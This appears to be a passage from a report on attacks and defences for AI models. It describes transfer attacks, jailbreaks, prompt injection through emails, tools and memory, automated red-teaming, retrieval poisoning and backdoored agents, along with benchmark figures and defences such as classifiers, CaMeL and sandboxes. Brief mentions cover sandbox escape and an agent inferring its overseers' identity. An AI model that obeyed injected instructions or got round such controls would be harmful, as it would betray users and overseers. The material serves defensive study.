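Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which an API customer doesn't have. An attacker can instead build the adversarial example on a different model and send it to the target. It often works there too, since models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They had an online service label 6,400 images of handwritten digits, trained their own classifier on the labeled images, and used it to build adversarial examples. The service misclassified 84% of these.

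An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the target's own answers. If the API returns a score f(x), the attacker changes one input value by a small amount h in each direction and compares the results:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ [ f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ] / 2h

Here e_i stands for a change to the i-th value alone. This method, called finite differences, uses two queries for each value, so one gradient for the image above requires 301,056 queries. An attack that uses 20 gradients would need about six million queries.

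In 2018, Ilyas and others considerably reduced the number of queries needed by changing all the values at once in random directions and averaging the results. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient, which is enough for the attack. Their attack on a standard image classifier succeeded on more than 99% of images, with a median of about 11,500 queries.

Neither method works directly on text, because a token can't change by 1/255. The attacker has to replace it with another token or leave it alone. Attacks on language models therefore rely on a search for effective wording or on a person who knows how to mislead the model.

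### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, while in a prompt injection the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarize her inbox, the agent may follow those instructions as if they came from her.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against this kind of attack. Forwarding messages is a normal task for an email agent, and the only thing wrong with the request is who made it. The model has to work that out from a single sequence of tokens:

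P( next token | developer's instructions, user's request, email )

Developers put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes a command in an email with the same weights as a command from the user. Whether it ignores the email's command depends on what it learned in training, and an attacker can look for wording that this training fails to handle.

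Database software once had a similar weakness, which programmers can now avoid by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets data as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has therefore warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved at the model level, according to the blog Superalign. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has admitted much the same.

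A strict rule against following instructions found in files would make agents much less useful. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to install software by following the guide that comes with it. A stranger wrote that guide, so the agent must decide which of its instructions serve the programmer's purpose.

Connecting an agent to more tools also gives attackers more places to leave instructions. An agent learns when to use each tool from a description written by the tool's supplier. Zhang and colleagues report over 10,000 public servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They attribute injection to connecting models to outside data and tools, and argue that defences designed for a system that only answers questions don't transfer cleanly to one that acts.

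### Automated search

People still find many jailbreaks and injections by hand, but programs can also search for them. Such a program generally proposes an input, scores the target's response and uses the score to propose a better input. It can use gradient search if the attacker has the target's weights; otherwise, another language model can write the attempts and use the failures to improve later ones.

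Adversarial inputs found on one model often work on others, as adversarial images do. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for such inputs on open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. The inputs succeeded on 66% of harmful requests with Google's PaLM 2, but on only 2.1% with Claude 2.

Developers now train models for this search. OpenAI built an automated red-teamer through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that existing red-teaming methods didn't scale and that the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests. Gray Swan's Shade combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human attackers.

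### Planted documents and memories

Many systems look up documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software represents the question and every stored document as vectors, then gives the model the few documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. An attacker who can add documents to the collection doesn't need to influence training.

*PoisonedRAG* (Wei Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often planted documents make a model give an attacker's chosen answer. Each document had to resemble the chosen question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Planting five documents per question in a collection of millions produced that answer over 90% of the time.

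A large collection gives little protection because the planted documents compete only with genuine documents about the same question. In the standard set-up the model received five documents, so the attacker could supply all of them. Questions that little has been written about should be the easiest targets, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites mostly in answers to obscure questions. Unlike poison in the weights, poison in a collection is easy to remove once someone has found it.

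An agent's memory is harder to protect because the agent writes it. Many agents save notes or records of past tasks and consult them later. If an agent saves an attacker's instruction as a note, it may act on the instruction weeks after the user closed the page that contained it. Shen Dong and colleagues showed in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025) that an attacker may not need direct access to the memory. They used ordinary queries to plant malicious records in a memory that several users shared, and the records later misled the agent when it worked for someone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that separate research teams demonstrated four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, one of which involved poisoned memory.

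### How often injections succeed now

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of its current top model, contains some of the most detailed figures. One set comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacker tries to make the agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.

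| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (best of the other developers' models) | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Attack success rates against most other models were between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. In late 2025, success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had reached up to 92% in a Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder, but that test may have used different attacks and allowed more attempts.

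These figures measure how well old attacks transfer. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that people had written against other models in its competitions and that had worked on several of them. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody designed the attacks for the models in the table. Newer attacks also make a difference. Opus 5's score within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in the later report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

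The other tests in the system card give the attacker more help. In the coding and screen-control tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios themselves, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it against the newer ones. The browsing test reused attacks that had originally been developed against Claude Opus 4.7. The results for Fable 5.1 were as follows:

| What the agent was doing | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with added safeguards |
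|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The coding figures are weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 itself behaves. In the test with the stronger Shade, a classifier that looks for hacking diverted about 64% of requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was in one of these diverted requests. Opus 4.8 must therefore have obeyed the injected instruction in almost nine out of ten of the requests it received. Fable answered 2,826 requests directly and obeyed the injected instruction in none of them. But the classifier had already diverted the most suspicious requests, so this doesn't show how Fable would have handled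 those. The safeguard against hacking had left users more exposed to injected instructions, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact task and would risk detection if they tried 200 times. But an attacker who emails many people also gets many tries.

Progress since early 2026 has been uneven. VentureBeat reported that in February, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The second figure corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios, compared with 2 of 14 for Fable 5.1. In coding, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the same February tests, yet the stronger version of Shade broke the newer Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. The attacks probably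 improved faster than the model did, although the scenarios may also have changed.

Outside testers rank the models differently. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system. Its results are labelled k = 5, which usually means five attempts per case.

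| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models overlap so much that their order means little. PromptArmor sells security for AI agents and advertises the benchmark's high success rates against leading models, so it has an interest in finding attacks that work. Still, its results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave only a general description for that claim.

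### How often jailbreaks succeed now

Some harmful requests succeed without any jailbreak. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, without its production safeguards, on 61 plainly malicious coding requests, sending each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also refused 85.7% of 112 harmful computer tasks, in areas such as surveillance. Evaluators need to compare a jailbreak's success rate with the rate at which harmful requests succeed without one.

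OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per request, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed after rewording the same request many times. They also cover only the model's refusals, while OpenAI's full system adds classifiers and account monitoring.

Longer conversations help attackers. Superalign cites independent tests in which success rates rose from below 10% to more than 70% when the attacker could keep adjusting the attack over several turns. OpenAI accordingly tests fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks separately in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

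Developers also look for jailbreaks that would cause exceptional harm. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. Outsiders' claims to have found one are hard to settle. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of his examples hadn't come from Fable and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. A user who sees only the answers may struggle to dispute either point, because he can't check which model produced them and may not be able to judge how useful the information would be to an expert.

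### Injections in the wild

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools that use prompt injection to target agents.

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data from the machines they were running on, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. Its statement confirms that working agents received them, but not that any agent handed over data. Alibaba Cloud didn't have to break into anything to send the prompts, because an agent that uses an online service reads what the service sends back.

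## How well do defences against hostile inputs work?

One way to protect a model from hostile inputs is to train it on them. In adversarial training, the developer keeps attacking the model during training and teaches it the right answer to each altered input. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

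min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is a change no larger than ε. The inner maximum is the worst an attacker can do against a model with the current weights θ. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights for which even that worst case does little harm.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. If the score favours the correct class by a margin m, the worst allowed change reduces the margin to m − ε·Σ|w_i|. Larger weights increase this reduction, so training keeps only weights whose patterns are informative enough to outweigh it. The classifier therefore stops using many weak patterns that helped it classify ordinary images, which is one reason adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy.

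Madry and colleagues tested deep networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of normal images correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3% and raised the second to 45.8%. It took about eight times as much computing because each update first required seven attack steps. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to about 74%, still far below what the best networks achieve on normal images.

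The attack used in training has to be strong. When Madry and colleagues trained a network against a weaker, single-step attack, it withstood that attack 95.1% of the time and the stronger attack 0.0%.

This is a serious problem for language models, because strong attacks on text are slow to compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that a well-known gradient search takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce one short adversarial string. Few developers could run that search for every training example. Many train on attacks collected in advance, and OpenAI's self-play training is an attempt to improve on this.

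### A guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training gives no assurance against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing does, for small changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies (more than half) gets the top answer, no change smaller than

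R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and R is an ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the copies still land where they did before.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255, which is invisible, moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. This is more than R, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. More noise would increase R if p stayed the same, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images.

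Free text has no useful equivalent of this radius, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes the meaning. Adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a complete paraphrase may keep its meaning. Researchers can guarantee that a text classifier's answer will stay the same if a limited number of words are replaced, but an attacker writing a malicious email chooses every word and has no original to stay close to.

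### Defences that only look strong

Most other defences come with no guarantee, so their reputation depends on the attacks that researchers have tried. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how misleading this can be in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. For example, a system might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the fragile patterns are still there, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. The resulting changes often still work.

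Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, broke six of these completely and one partly. According to the paper, a tester's attack is probably flawed if it works better without access to the model's weights than with it, or if it fails even when allowed to change the image without limit.

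Seven years later, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere found the same problem when they tested 12 published defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some defences added protective wording to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a separate detector, and some relied on a secret check. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The options were gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

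Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Against one model trained to resist injections, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive attack 96%. The most resistant of four detectors let 71% of attacks through. Against one of the secret checks, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% when the attacker did. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

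These attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see a confidence score after each attempt. The results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not what resources a real attacker would need to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### Screening questions and answers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented screening system in commercial use. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, Anthropic uses this list to generate many artificial examples, then trains classifiers on them to recognise harmful conversations. The company can adapt the system to a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples. The versions tested so far focus on chemical, biological, radiological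 and nuclear weapons.

The original system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Attackers also found ways to make the prompt and the answer look harmless when judged separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that judges the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

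To save computing, the new system screens conversations in two stages. Its first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations that the protected model produces anyway:

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W and b are learned, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe's mistakes differ from the classifier's.

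Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
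|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. But the evidence that it is more robust than the older design is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three to four high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The two systems also protected different Claude models in the tests. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that has no probe.

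The savings are much clearer. The new system costs 3.5% as much as the older classifiers, so if those still added about 23% to the cost of running the model, the new system adds less than 1% to it. It refuses one query in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists are likely to be refused more often than the average user.

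Classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful, because the disguise needed to evade them can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions with two methods that attackers had used to evade the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. The gap between these results suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy only slightly.

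### How long a jailbreak takes

A determined expert can usually get past a system's defences, so how long it takes is more informative than whether it can be done. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. Doing the same with the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

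This comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended domains. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available methods worked on some recent ones. A model's defences can also vary by domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

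More capable models aren't automatically harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes improvements in robustness mainly to the effort developers put into their safeguards.

Results from 2026 fit this explanation. In July, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that the test did not break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even well-defended systems remain vulnerable to specialists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot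 in about six hours. In February, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make the need for hours of expert work a less reliable barrier.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Training and screening are both meant to stop the model from being fooled. Another approach is to limit the harm that can follow if it is fooled. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models, one that makes decisions and one that reads untrusted material.

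Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Monday's meeting notes and email the summary to Julie.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
2. The reading model receives the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

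If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to forward them to a stranger, the reading model may produce a strange summary. But the program contains only one email, to Julie, and nothing in the notes can add another. The policy is for cases where the danger lies in the data, such as when the program takes the recipient's address from the notes. The policy could then block confidential material from being sent to that address.

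*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in its original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections and kept task performance comparable on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but find a much larger loss of task performance: *SecureClaw* (2026), *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that delegate to other agents.

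| Test | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | Completed 29 of 97 |
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, policy checks on (Garby and colleagues) | None | Completed 37.5%, about half the rate with the checks off |
| Several cooperating agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 points fewer completed, on a separate benchmark |

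Much of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write a program for handling a file it has never seen, and can't revise the program when something unexpected happens. Better models cope with this more easily. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, nearly every step depends on what appears next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of the defence for such agents kept at most 57% of the original performance.

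The policy checks cause further losses because some legitimate tasks look just like attacks. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay the bill in a file, which means sending money to an account number from an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built an agent with an explicit way to mark such data as trusted, and it completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on. The attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs under attack. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

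In the same study, 97 of 144 combinations of banking task and attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so CaMeL's separation blocks these attacks without any policy. The other 47 could succeed within a legitimate plan, and stopping them depends on the policy.

CaMeL's benefit is harder to measure for the newest models. Without it, the attacks used by Peters-Gill and colleagues succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company that added CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would therefore lose usefulness and gain no protection against these particular attacks. However, they came from a fixed benchmark, and most of the 12 broken defences also had low attack success rates on fixed benchmarks, so GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks. CaMeL has the advantage that its separation doesn't depend on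 recognising an attack.

That separation can still fail when one CaMeL agent sends a request to another. If the request includes text from a file, the second agent treats that text as its user's instructions. All the attacks that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent tests worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average.

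### Limiting what an agent may do

A developer can limit damage without redesigning the agent by giving it only the permissions its task requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who recommend going further and building agents that can't attempt arbitrary tasks.

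Checking each permission separately isn't enough. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email can leak the files without breaking either rule. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore adds forbidden combinations, which software outside the model enforces over a whole session. When one agent delegates to another, the new agent's limits are

(A₁ ∩ A₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the actions that the delegating agent and the new agent's role allow, and X₁ and X₂ are their forbidden combinations. The new agent may do only what both sets allow, and every prohibition from either side still applies. Permissions can therefore shrink along a chain of agents but never grow.

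Muruaga tested these limits by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's run, as if the model had already obeyed. On AgentDojo, data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation, such as altering a payment, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' task completion rate dropped by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. Manipulation is harder to stop because the limits apply to kinds of action and don't check every detail, such as whether an account number is correct.

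A list of approved payees would check that detail, but it can also block a legitimate first payment to someone new. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), this reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Both models had already resisted every attack in the test without the list.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions is more flexible. Muruaga points out that the confirmation has to be built into the software, because the model can ignore a prompt that tells it to "always ask". Users must also be able to judge what they are approving. Someone who sees a payment request with the right amount and a plausible name may not notice a wrong account number, and people who confirm dozens of harmless actions a day tend to stop reading the requests.

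A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It limits the harm from a mistaken command, provided the agent can't get out. In March 2026 AISI released a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape. A sandbox that contains an agent's actions may still let it learn more than its operators intended. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and pieced together some of the institute's research activity, despite countermeasures.

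All these limits also restrict a backdoored agent, because they apply to an action whatever the reason for it. CaMeL's protection depends on where the trigger appears. If the trigger is a rare string on a web page, it reaches only the reading model, which has no tools. If it is an ordinary file path in the user's request, like the one that set off the agents poisoned by Hu and colleagues, it reaches the planning model, which may write the malicious step into the program. Only the policy checks then remain, and according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupted.

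A sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses would stop Hu and colleagues' agents from downloading the attacker's script, even if nobody knew the backdoor existed. It would not stop a coding agent whose backdoor makes it write subtly insecure software, because the agent is allowed to write software.

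## Does secrecy hinder attackers more than testers?

A developer can also try to protect a model by keeping its design secret. Cryptographers have distrusted such secrecy since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and random, and its owners can replace it within minutes if it leaks, but a design that thousands of people use is slow to replace, and one of those people will eventually reveal it.

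Publishing a design also attracts free testing. When NIST needed a new encryption standard, it announced 15 candidate ciphers in 1998, and cryptographers around the world spent two years trying to break them before it chose one.

### The weights as a key

The weights are the obvious candidate for the key in an AI model. If they are the key, the developer may keep them secret, but the model should stay secure even when attackers know its architecture, training method and filters.

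The weights resemble a key in that anyone who obtains them can get around both the refusals and the filters. But they make a bad key, because training a replacement takes a developer months and the thief still has a working model. Every answer from a model also carries some information about its weights, while a good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about its key. And unlike two random keys, models trained on similar data share weaknesses, so adversarial inputs built on an open model often transfer to a closed one.

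The weights are also valuable in themselves, unlike a key. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good argument against relying on a secret architecture or filter, but it gives no reason to publish weights.

### What developers withhold, and why

Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored leading AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had made the index harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged, so the fall doesn't measure secrecy alone. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

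Companies scored poorly on disclosing where their training data came from and what it contains. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six of them (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) as scoring zero for basic information about the model, including its size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26, so releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization. The transparency scores cover the companies' main models as of May 2025.

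Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. Someone who steals the weights gets an expensive model without paying to train it, and nobody can recall the copy. Details of the training data would help an attacker choose where to publish poisoned data, and details of a filter would help someone write a jailbreak. Developers also work out their architectures and data recipes through many expensive experiments, which a rival who read about the results could skip.

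Language models also differ from ciphers in a way that supports the developers' case for secrecy. Openness works in cryptography because designers can repair or discard a weak cipher. Nobody knows how to build a language model that reliably resists jailbreaks or prompt injections, so publishing the details of a defence may expose a weakness that the developer can't fix.

Some secrecy mainly protects the company. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a list of training sources would help future plaintiffs.

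### What secrecy costs an attacker

Secrecy hinders poisoning less than it hinders the other attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture, because about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Not knowing the learning rate is more of a problem, because the attacker has to plant extra examples to be safe. Hiding the list of data sources would stop an attacker who buys expired domains from that list, but not one who posts comments across the web without knowing which pages the developer will use.

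Secrecy makes extraction much more expensive. Before providers restricted access to logits, researchers found the exact hidden dimension of several OpenAI models for at most $800 each. The later attack by Ellis and colleagues would typically cost about $400,000 and gives only an estimate. Distillation needs only the text of a model's answers, although hiding the model's reasoning makes those answers less useful for training a student model.

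For inference-time attacks, the effect of secrecy depends on what the developer hides. Hidden weights stop an attacker from training the refusals away and from calculating gradients on the model itself. Hiding how a defence works helps less. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers who didn't know how one check worked still got past it about three quarters of the time.

### What a tester can't do from outside

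A tester who sees only outputs faces the same obstacles as an attacker but has a harder job. The attacker needs one input that works, while the tester wants to know that no such inputs exist, or at least that they are rare.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how black-box access limits testers. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. This makes the tests unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient black-box test. The tester also can't examine the model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

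A tester who has the weights can calculate attacks instead of guessing them, and can check whether a defence merely masks the gradient. The tester can also alter the activations directly, which may reveal a failure that no known input triggers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions they think of. A white-box tester can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't tailor its answers either. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching answers, though the model might store the information in a form that the classifiers can't read.

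A tester with access to the training data can also search it for poisoned examples, and one with documentation of what the developer has already tested can test other things.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

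p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

The tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of such prompts. On a service that handles 100 million similar requests a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures.

The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary prompts, the sample has about a 0.001% chance of containing it, so the test results would almost certainly be the same with or without the backdoor. The attacker, however, can include the trigger in every prompt.

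The bound also weakens if the tests resemble one another. Suppose the tester wrote 100 scenarios and made 100 variants of each. If all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to 3%.

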